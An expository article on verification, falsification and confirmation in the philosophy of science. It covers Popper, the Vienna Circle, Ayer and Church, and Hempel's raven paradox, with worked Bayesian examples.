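# Falsification and verification as methods of evaluating scientific theories

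## What it means to verify, confirm or refute a theory

Verification and falsification are two ways of using observation to judge a scientific theory. To verify a theory, a scientist gathers observations that agree with it. To falsify a theory, a scientist looks for observations that conflict with it and, if any are found, counts it as refuted. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made the contrast famous. He held that scientists should try to refute their theories, because a single observation can contradict a theory about every case of a kind, but no number of observations can establish it. Other philosophers have replied that the two methods are either both valid or both invalid, or that neither is conclusive.

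Part of the dispute arises because people often use "verify" and "confirm" interchangeably in everyday speech. To verify a statement, in the strict sense, is to establish conclusively by observation that it is true. To confirm it is only to make it more credible with evidence that falls short of proof. A doctor who says a scan "confirmed" a diagnosis usually means what philosophers mean by "verified". To refute or falsify a theory is to reject it because accepted observations contradict it.

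### Singular, universal and existential statements

Whether an observation can verify, confirm or refute a claim depends on the claim's logical form. "The swan on the pond this morning is white" is a singular statement, because it concerns a particular thing at a particular place and time. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, distinguishes such statements by their use of a name or a substitute for one, such as a date, a map reference or a pointing finger. Even coordinates depend on names, because their starting point has to be fixed by a name such as "Greenwich".

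"All swans are white" is a universal statement. It covers every swan that has lived or will live, anywhere, and it contains no proper names. "All the swans on the pond this morning are white" amounts to a short list of singular statements, one for each swan, and anyone could settle it by walking round the pond. Laws of nature are universal in the unrestricted sense, so philosophers often use the first statement as a simple example of one.

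"There is a black swan" is an existential statement, a claim that something of a certain kind exists somewhere. Denying a universal statement amounts to asserting an existential one, and vice versa. For example, if not all swans are white, then there is a swan that is not white. Popper used this relation to restate laws as prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", which one working machine would refute.

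| Kind of statement | Example | Could observation verify it? | Could observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The swan on this pond is white | Yes | Yes |
| Universal | All swans are white | No | Yes |
| Existential | There is a black swan | Yes | No |

Both "No" entries are there because nobody can search all of space and time to check that no black swan or unicorn exists. The "Yes" entries assume that people accept the observation reports, but even "this swan is white" could be a mistake about the light or the bird.

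Popper argued that an existential claim becomes testable as part of a larger body of universal statements. His example was the element hafnium, atomic number 72. Chemists could not test the bare claim that such an element exists, and their searches failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom.

### Two forms of argument

Nobody can observe that all swans are white, so a scientist tests the theory by deriving a prediction about a particular case and checking it by observation. The theory and the assumption that the bird behind the reeds is a swan together imply that the bird is white. Philosophers call this assumption an initial condition.

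Suppose the bird turns out to be black. Then the argument runs:

- If the theory is true, the bird is white.
- The bird is not white.
- Therefore the theory is false.

Logicians call this form *modus tollens*, and it is valid: there is no possible situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Now suppose the bird is white:

- If the theory is true, the bird is white.
- The bird is white.
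- Therefore the theory is true.

This form, affirming the consequent, is invalid. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, since a black swan could live on another continent. A rival theory, "European swans are white and all others are black", also predicts that a swan on a European pond will be white, so seeing a white one there does not show which theory is true. Observing a thousand more European swans would leave the argument invalid for the same reason.

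In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book, Popper argued from a logical asymmetry: we can deduce from singular statements that a universal statement is false, but never that it is true.

The first premise of *modus tollens* includes the initial condition, here that the bird is a swan. Popper was explicit that a failed prediction counts against everything used to derive it, so a black bird that turns out to be a coot does not refute the theory about swans. Nothing follows *deductively* about the theory's truth from a white bird, but this leaves open whether the bird is some evidence for it. Popper called a theory that has stood up to severe tests "corroborated", by which he meant a report on its record so far, not an estimate of how likely it is to be true.

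### Vienna, and the two meanings of verificationism

Popper worked out these views in Vienna, in argument with a group of philosophers and scientists known as the Vienna Circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), they met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick during term from 1924 to 1936, often weekly. The logician Rudolf Carnap joined in 1926 and signed the group's manifesto in 1929 with the social scientist Otto Neurath and the mathematician Hans Hahn. The group wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics (claims about reality that no observation could bear on) by showing that such claims have no factual meaning.

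Popper studied with Hahn and discussed the group's doctrines with Carnap but never belonged to the group. Schlick and the physicist Philipp Frank nevertheless published his book, in German, in the series they edited in the autumn of 1934. By then the group was breaking up. Neurath fled to Holland that year, and Carnap left for the United States in 1935. A former student murdered Schlick in 1936, and Popper went to New Zealand in 1937.

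In its first sense, verificationism is the doctrine about meaning that the Circle used against metaphysics. It holds that, apart from statements that are true or false by logic or definition alone, a statement has factual meaning only if observation could verify it. Schlick required that a genuine statement "must be capable of conclusive verification". "There is a chair in the next room" meets this requirement because one can go and look, but a claim about the ultimate nature of causation does not. The check need only be conceivable, not actually carried out.

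Read strictly, the verification criterion of meaning also rules out "all swans are white" and every law of physics. Members of the Vienna Circle saw this problem. Schlick held that laws are not really statements, but rules for producing statements about particular cases. Hahn preferred to weaken the criterion, and by the mid-1930s Carnap required only that observation be able to confirm a statement to some extent. Most English-speaking readers first read Popper's book in its 1959 translation, more than twenty years after Carnap had given up the doctrine it attacks.

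People also use "verificationism" for the habit of judging a theory by the evidence that agrees with it. This habit has no necessary connection with views about meaning, since a biologist who has never heard of Schlick may collect favourable cases and a follower of Schlick may look for unfavourable ones. Popper criticised astrologers for the habit. He granted that they had a "stupendous mass of empirical evidence" drawn from horoscopes and biographies, but thought it did nothing to make astrology scientific. He made a similar complaint about the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst can explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirecting of a desire toward something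 admirable. Both acts then agree with the theory, and so would anything else the men had done.

Schlick's doctrine about meaning failed, but someone who rejects it entirely can still reasonably think that a long run of successful predictions counts in a theory's favour.

### What falsificationism refers to

The word "falsificationism" is just as loose. Sometimes it refers to a criterion for what counts as science. Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it contradicts at least one statement that an observer could conceivably report. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather would contradict it. Falsifiability in this sense is a logical property, so true theories can be falsifiable too. Popper recommended the criterion as a useful convention and did not claim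 to have discovered it in nature.

People also use "falsification" to mean a set of rules for testing. Popper added these rules because he accepted the objection that logic alone doesn't stop a defender from saving a theory by changing a definition, adding an assumption or refusing to believe the experimenter. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he compared them to the rules of chess. One rule is that testing never ends, and a scientist who declares a statement finally verified "retires from the game". Another forbids dropping a hypothesis that has stood up to tests unless there is a good reason, such as a better testable replacement. A higher rule is that no other rule may protect a statement from falsification.

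Finally, rejecting a particular theory is better called falsification. It requires both a logical contradiction and a decision to accept the contrary observation as genuine. Popper acknowledged that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced," since a defender may always blame the experiment or hope that the discrepancy will go away.

A theory can be falsifiable even if its defenders refuse to accept a refutation. "All swans are white" was falsifiable before Europeans saw the black swans of Australia, and it still is now that everybody has rejected it. Someone who defended it by insisting that black swans are not really swans would be breaking Popper's rules. Marxism was his own example of this fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought Marxism had begun as a science with real predictions, and that its followers spoiled it by patching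 the theory each time a prediction failed. He objected that psychoanalysis, by contrast, had never excluded any behaviour.

Popper used falsifiability to separate meaningful statements that experience can test from meaningful statements that it cannot. Among the untestable ones he placed early speculation about atoms, which he credited with helping science along. Critics often took falsifiability for a test of meaning, probably because the verifiability criterion he was attacking was one, but he called that reading a "sheer myth". He repeated the point in a sequel, *Realism and the Aim of Science*: "I do not attempt to demarcate between sense and nonsense." His criterion therefore doesn't compete with Schlick's, which was meant to determine which statements have factual content.

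### Evidence as a change in the odds

Neither argument form has any place for evidence that counts a little. Probability theory does, through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use when written with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 is the same as odds of 2 to 1. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

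The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the hypothesis is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

*Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One person in 200 has a certain disease, so the old odds that a randomly chosen person has it are 1 to 199. The test comes out positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 99/2, or 49.5, and the new odds are 49.5 to 199, about 1 to 4. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 20,000 people, 100 are ill and 99 of those test positive, while 19,900 are well and 398 of those test positive. A positive result confirms the hypothesis that the person is ill, multiplying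 its odds by almost fifty, but it comes nowhere close to verifying it, because the person is still probably healthy.

Evidence can also agree with a hypothesis and still count against it. In another of their examples, investigators find blood from two people at a crime scene. One trace is type O, which 60% of the local population has, and the other is type AB, which 1% has. A suspect, Oliver, has type O, yet this match is weak evidence that he was *not* present. If he and one unknown person left the blood, the probability of these findings is the probability that the unknown person has type AB, which is 0.01. If two unknown people left it, the probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 0.83.

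The same scheme applies to the swans. If all swans are white, the probability of meeting a black one is zero, so the likelihood ratio of a black swan is zero and the new odds are zero, however high they were before. This is the numerical form of *modus tollens*. A white swan has probability 1 if the theory is true. Suppose that 95% of swans are white if it is false. The ratio is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so one white swan barely raises the odds, though a hundred picked at random would multiply them by about 169.

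Popper rejected Bayes's rule as an account of how theories gain their standing. The rule requires prior odds, and he argued that any attempt to justify a probability for a universal theory must rest on a principle of induction, which permits reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that this principle would itself need justifying.

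## Why a universal theory cannot be verified

Reports of white swans, however many, do not entail that all swans are white, because the reports could all be true and the generalization false. Inferring a law from observations would therefore require a principle of induction, which Popper refused to assume.

Laws of nature are harder to verify than claims about swans. There have presumably been only finitely many swans, so an immortal observer who could travel in time might inspect every one. Even this observer would have to know that nothing outside the list was a swan, which is itself a universal statement. A law of physics applies at every place and time. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) remarked that such a law has infinitely many instances, while people make only finitely many observations.

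### The principle of induction and the regress

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies induction, the everyday practice of reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People believe, for example, that bread will nourish them tomorrow because it always has. Logic alone does not justify this belief, because there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. Experience does not justify it either, because concluding that nature will stay regular because it has been regular so far is itself induction. Hume thought people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit.

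Popper credited Hume with the root of the argument and gave it the form of a regress:

1. Since observation reports do not entail a law, anyone who claims to know one from experience needs a further premise, a principle of induction. An example would be "If many things of a kind, observed in varied conditions, all have a property, then everything of that kind has it".
2. The principle is not a truth of logic, because one can deny it without contradiction. If logic guaranteed it, the step from observed swans to all swans would be ordinary deduction and there would be no problem to solve.
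3. The principle therefore makes a claim about the world, and a universal one, since it covers every kind of thing.
4. Suppose the reason for believing it is that it has worked so far. Then someone has to justify the step from "it has worked so far" to "it always works". That takes a higher principle of induction, about principles of induction, which in turn needs a higher one still, and so on without end.

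The sample principle in step 1 is false, because Europeans had seen many white swans in varied conditions before they saw a black one. A defender of induction would need a subtler principle, but steps 2 to 4 apply to any replacement.

Paitlová (2016), in *Problém statusu přírodních zákonů v Popperově rané teorii poznání*, traces the regress to a book that Popper wrote between 1930 and 1933 but did not publish until 1979. In it, Popper arranged principles in a hierarchy above the laws. A first-order principle justifies the laws, a second-order principle justifies the first, and so on. Each principle applies only to the level below, which gives the hierarchy a technical advantage over Hume's circle. A principle that supports itself has to apply to itself, and logicians of Popper's day suspected that such statements were meaningless.

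The German philosopher Immanuel Kant tried to avoid this regress by holding that we know the principle of induction independently of experience. He formulated it as the principle that everything has a cause. Popper found this ingenious but unsuccessful. Hans Reichenbach, who led a Berlin group allied with the Vienna Circle, defended the principle by pointing out that all of science accepts it. Without it, he said, science could not tell its theories apart from a poet's inventions. Popper answered that all of science might be mistaken, and that scientists could do without the principle anyway.

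Reichenbach also held that induction establishes only that laws are *probable*, but Popper argued that this leaves the problem of justifying induction unsolved. The principle of induction would then be "If many things of a kind have all had a property, then probably everything of that kind has it", which is still a universal claim that logic does not guarantee. Accepting it because it has worked in the past requires a higher principle to justify the inference that it will probably work in the future. Calling the principle itself only probable doesn't help, because that probability would also need justification.

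Popper drew two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that observation cannot verify a law. This requires only that observations do not entail the law, and by the mid-1930s most of the empiricists he was criticising accepted it. The stronger is that observation cannot make a law even slightly more probable. This also requires the argument that justifying induction by experience leads to a regress, which assumes that nobody is entitled to use a method of reasoning until they have justified it without using that method. That assumption may reasonably be doubted, because deduction does not meet the requirement either. Any argument that *modus tollens* is valid has to rely on some deductive rule. Popper excused deduction on the ground that its validity "is not in dispute", but in practice most people do not dispute the validity of expecting bread to nourish them either.

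Hume's result seems to clash with the empiricist belief that experience alone decides whether scientific statements are true or false. Popper thought the clash arises only if experience must be able to verify a statement as well as falsify it. If it's enough that experience could show a law to be false, a scientist can accept both Hume's result and empiricism.

### Laws as summaries and laws as rules

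The Vienna Circle had a more urgent problem, because some of its members had tied meaning to conclusive verification. In *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, Uebel (2019) traces this demand to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who told Schlick in December 1929 that a proposition nobody could ever verify completely would be meaningless. Uebel also shows how much the Circle's members disagreed about the demand. Those who accepted it could not treat a law of nature as a meaningful universal statement, so they had to explain what else it was.

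A law could be read as a summary of past observations. "All swans are white" would then be shorthand for "Every swan examined so far was white", which observation can verify. According to Paitlová, Popper called this view strict positivism in his early book and objected that it does not fit what scientists do. Physicists test a law on cases other than those that suggested it, and a summary of old cases implies nothing about new ones.

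In a 1931 paper on causality in physics, Schlick argued that laws are rules for producing statements. On this view, the law that metals expand when heated becomes something like "When you have established that a rod is metal and is being heated, write down that it will expand". This instruction is neither true nor false, so nobody has to verify it. The statement it produces is about a particular rod, and anyone can check it with a ruler. Schlick credited the idea to Wittgenstein, who according to Uebel seems to have taken it in 1929 from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Schlick could therefore treat the problem of induction as a confusion, because it asks how to justify universal statements about reality, and on his view there are no such statements.

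The proposal to treat laws as rules captures how physicists put initial conditions into a law and calculate a result, but it has serious problems. Popper complained that a doctrine designed to expel metaphysics and keep science had now put laws and metaphysics in the same class, since neither consisted of genuine statements. Leitgeb (2023) notes in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion* that it is also hard to make sense of the negation of a rule, or of two rules joined by "or". Yet scientists say that it is *not* the case that all swans are white, or that one of two proposed laws must be wrong. And an engineer who uses the rule about metals to leave gaps between rails expects it to go on producing true predictions. That expectation covers unobserved cases, so Hume's question applies to it just as it did to the law.

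### Carnap's replacement of verification by confirmation

Carnap and Hahn gave up strict verification instead. From 1932 they counted a universal statement as meaningful if one could derive observable consequences from it. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap went further and conceded that if verification means finally establishing truth, then nobody can verify any synthetic sentence at all. (A synthetic sentence is one whose truth depends on more than logic and definitions.)

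Carnap's example of a report about a particular thing was "There is a white sheet of paper on this table". To check it, one may look at the sheet, touch it, and if doubts remain run chemical tests. Each test checks a prediction derived from the sentence, and one could derive endless predictions. People stop after a few tests because they are sure enough for practical purposes. Carnap concluded that laws and reports about particular things differ only in the degree to which observation can settle them. He spoke of "gradually increasing confirmation" for both. If scientists keep testing instances of a law and find only positive ones, their confidence in it will grow step by step.

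Carnap called a sentence confirmable if we know what observations would support it, and testable if we also know how to bring those observations about. An astronomer may know what the flash of a certain kind of exploding star would look like but have no way to produce one. Carnap also thought that evidence never forces anyone to accept a sentence. Observations confirm it to some degree, and people then decide whether that degree is high enough. For a sentence such as "There is a white sheet of paper on this table", the evidence can be so overwhelming that the decision hardly matters, but he held that people still make one.

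Carnap acknowledged that Popper had already explained in detail why absolute verification is impossible, but the two still disagreed. Although Carnap gave up the claim that observation can verify laws, he still held that it can support them. He described how confidence in a law grows as positive instances accumulate, but he did not provide the justification for that confidence that the regress argument requires.

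### Ayer's criteria and Church's proof

Confirmation also had to replace verification in the attack on metaphysics. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer tried to state exactly how in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He distinguished strong verifiability, which requires that observation could settle a statement conclusively, from weak verifiability, which requires only that observation could make it probable. He asked only for the weak kind. His favourite target was the Absolute, the name that idealist philosophers such as F. H. Bradley gave to reality as a single all-inclusive whole.

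The first version of Ayer's criterion counted a statement as meaningful if, together with some further premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. "All swans are white" meets this criterion because, together with "This bird is a swan", it entails "This bird is white", which does not follow from "This bird is a swan" alone.

Unfortunately everything else passes too. Take "The Absolute is perfect" and add the premise "If the Absolute is perfect, this apple is red". Together they entail that the apple is red, and the added premise alone does not. Ayer admitted the fault in his second edition of 1946 and put limits on the further premises. The new criterion has two parts:

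- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails another observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of these premises must be analytic (true by logic or definition), directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

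A meaningful statement must be either analytic or verifiable in one of these ways. The premise about the Absolute and the apple no longer qualifies, because nobody has shown it to be verifiable.

The American logician Alonzo Church disposed of the new version in a two-page review of the book, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). He needed only three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. Let these be "The apple is red", "The swan is white" and "It is raining". Let S be any statement whatever, for instance "The Absolute is perfect". Now build this compound, K:

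Either the apple is not red and the swan is white, or it is raining and S is false.

The proof then takes three steps.

1. K is directly verifiable. Combine it with "The apple is red". That rules out K's alternative about the apple and the swan, so the alternative about the rain must hold, and it follows that it is raining. "The apple is red" does not entail this alone.
2. Combine K with S. If S is true, the alternative about the rain fails, so the one about the apple and the swan must hold, and it follows that the swan is white. Provided that K alone does not entail this, S is indirectly verifiable, because K is a permitted premise.
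3. Suppose instead that K alone does entail that the swan is white. Then each of its alternatives must entail it. In particular, "It is raining and S is false" entails that the swan is white. So the negation of S, together with "It is raining", entails an observation statement that "It is raining" does not entail alone. The negation of S is therefore directly verifiable.

For any statement S, either S or its negation passes. When S is the statement about the Absolute, S itself passes at step 2, because rain and an imperfect Absolute are compatible with a black swan. Since a statement is meaningful exactly when its negation is, every statement counts as meaningful, as it did under Ayer's first criterion. The argument works because logic allows unrelated sentences to be joined with "and" and "or", and entailment does not depend on whether the parts are related.

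### Hempel's review of the criteria

By 1950 several empiricist criteria of meaning had failed, and Carl Hempel surveyed them in *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950). Hempel was a German philosopher from Reichenbach's Berlin group who had moved to the United States. He asked whether each criterion allowed the statements science needs and excluded those empiricists wanted to rule out. Ayer reprinted the paper in his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959).

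He began with complete verifiability, on which a sentence has factual meaning only if some finite set of possible observation reports would entail it. This excludes all laws, for the reason Popper's argument began with. It also lets in too much. The report "This apple is red" entails "This apple is red or the Absolute is perfect", so that compound counts as meaningful despite its clause about the Absolute. Worst of all, the criterion can count a sentence as meaningful and its negation as meaningless. "There is a black swan" is meaningful, since one sighting would verify it, but "There is no black swan" is a universal statement and therefore meaningless. Yet if a sentence is true or false, its negation must be too.

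Complete falsifiability is no better than verifiability as a criterion of meaning, because it has the same defects in reverse. It makes "There is at least one unicorn" meaningless, because no finite set of observations could refute it. It makes "All swans are white and the Absolute is perfect" meaningful, because one black swan refutes the whole conjunction. It also counts "All swans are white" as meaningful but its negation as meaningless. "For every substance there is some solvent" is meaningless under both criteria, since no finite set of tests could prove it or show that some substance has no solvent. Hempel knew that Popper had proposed falsifiability for a different purpose and did not attribute this criterion to him.

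Hempel thought it useless to keep looking for the right logical link between single sentences and observation reports. He suggested describing a whole language instead, with a vocabulary of logical words such as "not", "all" and "some", words for observable properties, and anything definable from these. A sentence would have factual meaning if one could translate it into this language. Laws and existential statements qualify because the language contains "all" and "some". "The Absolute is perfect" does not, because its terms cannot be defined using observable properties.

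Many respectable scientific terms cannot be fully defined in terms of observations. For example, one might define "This object is at 20 degrees" as "If a thermometer is touching this object, it reads 20". In the standard logic that Hempel was using, a sentence of the form "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. The defining sentence is therefore true of a stone that no thermometer is touching. It is equally true with 500 in place of 20, so the stone has every temperature at once. Carnap had proposed a rule that avoids this absurdity: if a thermometer is touching an object, then the object is at 20 degrees if and only if the thermometer reads 20. But this rule leaves the temperature of the untouched stone open. Scientists can add rules for other instruments, but the result is still a partial specification, not a definition. According to Uebel, Hempel came to think that only large parts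 of a theory, or whole theories, have empirical meaning.

### What remained of verificationism

Uebel thinks that people who take this record as proof that verificationism is dead are confusing two doctrines, which the Vienna Circle did not always keep apart. The first, which Schlick took from Wittgenstein, is a theory of what a sentence's meaning is, namely its method of verification. The second, which Carnap proposed in 1928, before Wittgenstein's formula was in circulation, is a criterion for whether a sentence has factual meaning. Stating what a sentence means requires conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for its truth, but showing that it has a meaning requires only a necessary or a sufficient condition. Laws are therefore a fatal problem for Schlick's theory but not for Carnap's criterion. No observation is sufficient for the truth of "All swans are white", but a necessary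 condition of its truth is that the next swan is white, which we can observe.

Schlick and Carnap also disagreed about what "possible" verification meant. Schlick required only that verification be logically possible, so he counted claims about survival after death as meaningful, since one could wait and find out. Carnap required a procedure that the laws of nature allow, and Uebel doubts that Carnap would have accepted Schlick's example.

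A familiar objection is that verificationism refutes itself. "A statement has factual meaning only if observation could confirm it" does not seem to be a truth of logic, and it is hard to think of an observation that would confirm it, so by its own standard it is meaningless. Carnap answered that the principle was a proposal rather than an assertion, and should be judged by its usefulness. He was proposing to build the language of science so that every synthetic sentence in it is confirmable. Hilary Putnam replied that this was circular, because Carnap's reason for treating such matters as proposals was the verification principle itself. Uebel defends Carnap on the ground that he needed only practical reasons for proceeding this way, not a proof that everyone must.

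That defence is sound, but it implies that a metaphysician who rejects the proposal has made no mistake, and the Circle had originally wanted to show that metaphysicians were making one. Uebel concludes only that no one has yet shown an adequate criterion to be impossible for the constructed languages that interested Carnap, and that the matter deserves more work.

Some philosophers have tried to revive verificationism. *Minimal Verificationism* (2015) is a book-length attempt to derive an adequate criterion of meaningfulness using theories developed since the movement collapsed in the early 1960s. *Verificationism Revisited* keeps the demand that meaningful claims be testable but allows thought experiments, linguistic intuitions and simplicity to count as tests. Much of traditional philosophy then counts as meaningful, and the principle loses most of the strictness that Ayer valued.

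Leitgeb's defence is the most exact. He defines a sentence A as meaningful, relative to a stock of understood sentences and a range of reasonable degrees of belief, if learning A would change someone's confidence in at least one sentence in the stock. In his tennis example, someone who has never heard of a drop shot learns that Carlos Alcaraz won 35 out of 50 of them. They become no more or less confident that he won 35 points by hitting the ball so softly that it fell just behind the net. A tennis fan's confidence would change a great deal, because the fan knows that both descriptions fit the same shot.

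The link with confirmation follows from probability theory. Learning A raises the probability of B exactly when learning B raises the probability of A, and the same holds for lowering. Suppose that A has probability 0.5, B has probability 0.4, and both are true with probability 0.3. Learning A raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.3/0.5, which is 0.6. Learning B raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.3/0.4, which is 0.75. So A is meaningful in Leitgeb's sense if and only if some understood sentence would confirm or disconfirm it.

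Laws pass this test easily, since a white swan can raise the probability that all swans are white without verifying it. The trick that defeated Ayer's first criterion doesn't work against this one, because it relied on a free choice of extra premises, such as the one that connects the Absolute with the apple. Here the range of reasonable beliefs is fixed beforehand. But someone has to fix that range, and Leitgeb grants that Bradley's sentences about the Absolute may be meaningless relative to the beliefs of the Vienna Circle and meaningful relative to those of Bradley's colleagues at Oxford, some of whom might have seen the evolution of species as evidence for his sentences.

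## Confirming a theory by its positive instances

Carnap replaced verification with the gradual confirmation of a law by its positive instances. On this view, each white swan a zoologist finds adds a little support to "All swans are white". But Carnap did not define what makes an observation favourable to a law, and Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, found no satisfactory definition elsewhere.

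Hempel wanted rules of confirmation like those of deductive logic, where the validity of an argument depends only on the form of its sentences. A logician can tell whether an argument about swans is valid without knowing anything about swans. Hempel thought that form alone should also settle whether an observation report confirms a hypothesis. He did not seek rules for discovering laws, since a sound hypothesis may even come from a dream.

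### Nicod's criterion

The French philosopher Jean Nicod gave the most explicit account of positive instances. For a law of the form "All A are B", he held that an A that is B counts in favour of the law and an A that is not B counts against it. Hempel added that anything that is not an A is irrelevant. A black raven therefore confirms "All ravens are black", a white raven disconfirms it, and a shoe does neither.

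Hempel objected that the criterion makes confirmation depend on wording. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Whatever is not black is not a raven", because each rules out non-black ravens and nothing else. Yet Nicod's criterion treats them differently:

| Object | "All ravens are black" | "Whatever is not black is not a raven" |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | Confirms | Irrelevant |
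| White raven | Disconfirms | Disconfirms |
| Black boot | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| White shoe | Irrelevant | Confirms |

The law "All ravens are black" has an equivalent wording that no object could confirm: "Any raven that is not black both is and is not a raven." This is true if there are no non-black ravens, but a positive instance would have to be both a raven and not a raven.

A positive instance of a law about pairs of things can refute that law. Hempel's example was abstract, but a version about people is "If two people do not both like each other, then the first likes the second and the second does not like the first". Suppose Anna likes Ben but he does not like her. Anna and Ben, in that order, are a positive instance of the law, but the same pair in reverse order violates it. The law can be true only if everybody likes everybody.

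Hempel concluded that any adequate definition of confirmation must meet an *equivalence condition*, under which whatever confirms a sentence also confirms every logically equivalent sentence. His main reason was that scientists use laws to make predictions, and equivalent wordings yield the same predictions. It would be absurd to trust a prediction derived from one wording and distrust the same prediction derived from an equivalent one.

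### The paradox of the ravens

Hempel still thought Nicod was right that a thing that is both A and B confirms "All A are B", at least for simple laws about single objects. But combining this with the equivalence condition has a strange result:

1. A white shoe is not black and not a raven, so it confirms "Whatever is not black is not a raven".
2. That sentence is equivalent to "All ravens are black".
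3. By the equivalence condition, the white shoe confirms "All ravens are black".

The law "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", so a red pencil, a green leaf or a yellow cow also confirms it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman joked about the prospects for indoor ornithology, since the law could be confirmed without observing a bird. Worse, the law is also equivalent to "Anything that is or is not a raven is either not a raven or black". Everything is or is not a raven, so every object is a positive instance except a non-black raven, which would refute the law.

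Hempel considered two ways to avoid the paradox and rejected both. The first is to read "All ravens are black" as also asserting that ravens exist, and "Whatever is not black is not a raven" as also asserting that non-black things exist, so that the two sentences are no longer equivalent. But chemists treat "All sodium salts burn yellow" and "Whatever does not burn yellow is not a sodium salt" as interchangeable, and some laws describe extreme conditions that may never occur, so a law need not assert that such conditions exist. The second is to count only ravens as evidence for a law about ravens. But chemists also apply the law about sodium salts to unknown samples, and if the flame stays colourless, they conclude that the sample contains no sodium salt.

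Hempel accepted that a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black, and thought this only looks paradoxical. If a chemist holds a piece of ice in a colourless flame and sees no yellow, this seems to give no support to the law that sodium salts turn the flame yellow. Everyone knows beforehand that ice contains no sodium salt, so no result could have counted against the law. But if the chemist tests an unknown substance, sees no yellow, and then finds by analysis that it contains no sodium salt, the result does seem to support the law. Hempel thought that people dismiss the white shoe because they already know that it is not a raven, and that they would accept it as support if they considered only the report "This is not black and not a raven".

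This explanation is plausible, but it conflicts with Hempel's own theory of confirmation. Fitelson and Hawthorne point out in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* that in his theory, evidence that confirms a hypothesis on its own still confirms it whatever else we know. The shoe should therefore support the law even for someone who already knows it is a shoe. Probability theory has no such rule, because the support that evidence gives a hypothesis can depend on what a person already knows.

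### How much a raven or a shoe adds

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum proposed in 1940 that a non-black thing that is not a raven confirms the law that all ravens are black, but less than a black raven does, because there are far more non-black things than ravens.

Suppose that there are 100 ravens and a million non-black things, and compare the law "All ravens are black" with the alternative "Exactly one raven is not black". A raven drawn at random is certain to be black if the law is true and has a 99/100 probability of being black if the alternative is true. A black raven therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 100/99, which raises the odds on the law by about 1%. A non-black thing drawn at random is certain not to be a raven if the law is true and has a 999,999/1,000,000 probability of not being one if the alternative is true. Finding that it is not a raven gives a likelihood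 ratio of 1,000,000/999,999, which raises the odds by about a ten-thousandth of 1%. Both draws test the law, because either could have turned up a non-black raven, but if there were one, the chance of drawing it would be one in a hundred among the ravens and one in a million among the non-black things.

The support from non-black things accumulates, however. Drawing 10,000 different non-black things and finding no raven gives a ratio of 1,000,000/990,000, or 100/99, the same as one black raven. Checking all million non-black things would prove the law without seeing a raven. A person who comes across things at random sees 10,000 non-black things for every raven, so shoes, leaves and cows would together support the law about as much as the ravens do.

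The small size of the ratio therefore does not fully explain why people ignore shoes, and Hempel's point about the ice explains it better. Someone who opens a shoe cupboard runs no risk of finding a white raven. The probability that a shoe in it is white is the same whether or not all ravens are black, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the shoe provides no evidence. Examining indoor objects would provide evidence about ravens only if the observer picked out non-black things without knowing what they were and then checked whether they were ravens.

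Hempel had another doubt about the numbers because they depend on what one counts. Physicists often describe the world by regions of space and time instead of objects. Infinitely many regions contain a raven and infinitely many contain something non-black, and neither infinity is larger.

### A black crow that counts against the law

The calculation also assumed that there are 100 ravens and a million non-black things whether or not the law is true. Fitelson and Hawthorne explain that most Bayesian answers to the paradox similarly assume that the truth of the law does not affect the probability that a randomly chosen object is a raven, or that it is non-black. They also report that the philosopher Peter Vranas found no good argument for this assumption in the literature.

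Without that assumption, even a black raven can count against the law. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, showed this with an example about crows. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability that a random bird is a black crow | about 0.0001 | about 0.001 |

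A positive instance of a law can be evidence against it. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. The law "All crows are black" is true in World 1 and false in World 2, but black crows make up ten times as large a share of all birds in World 2. A bird picked at random from all the birds is therefore ten times as likely to be a black crow in World 2. If the odds on the law were even before we picked a black crow this way, they are now about 1 to 10.

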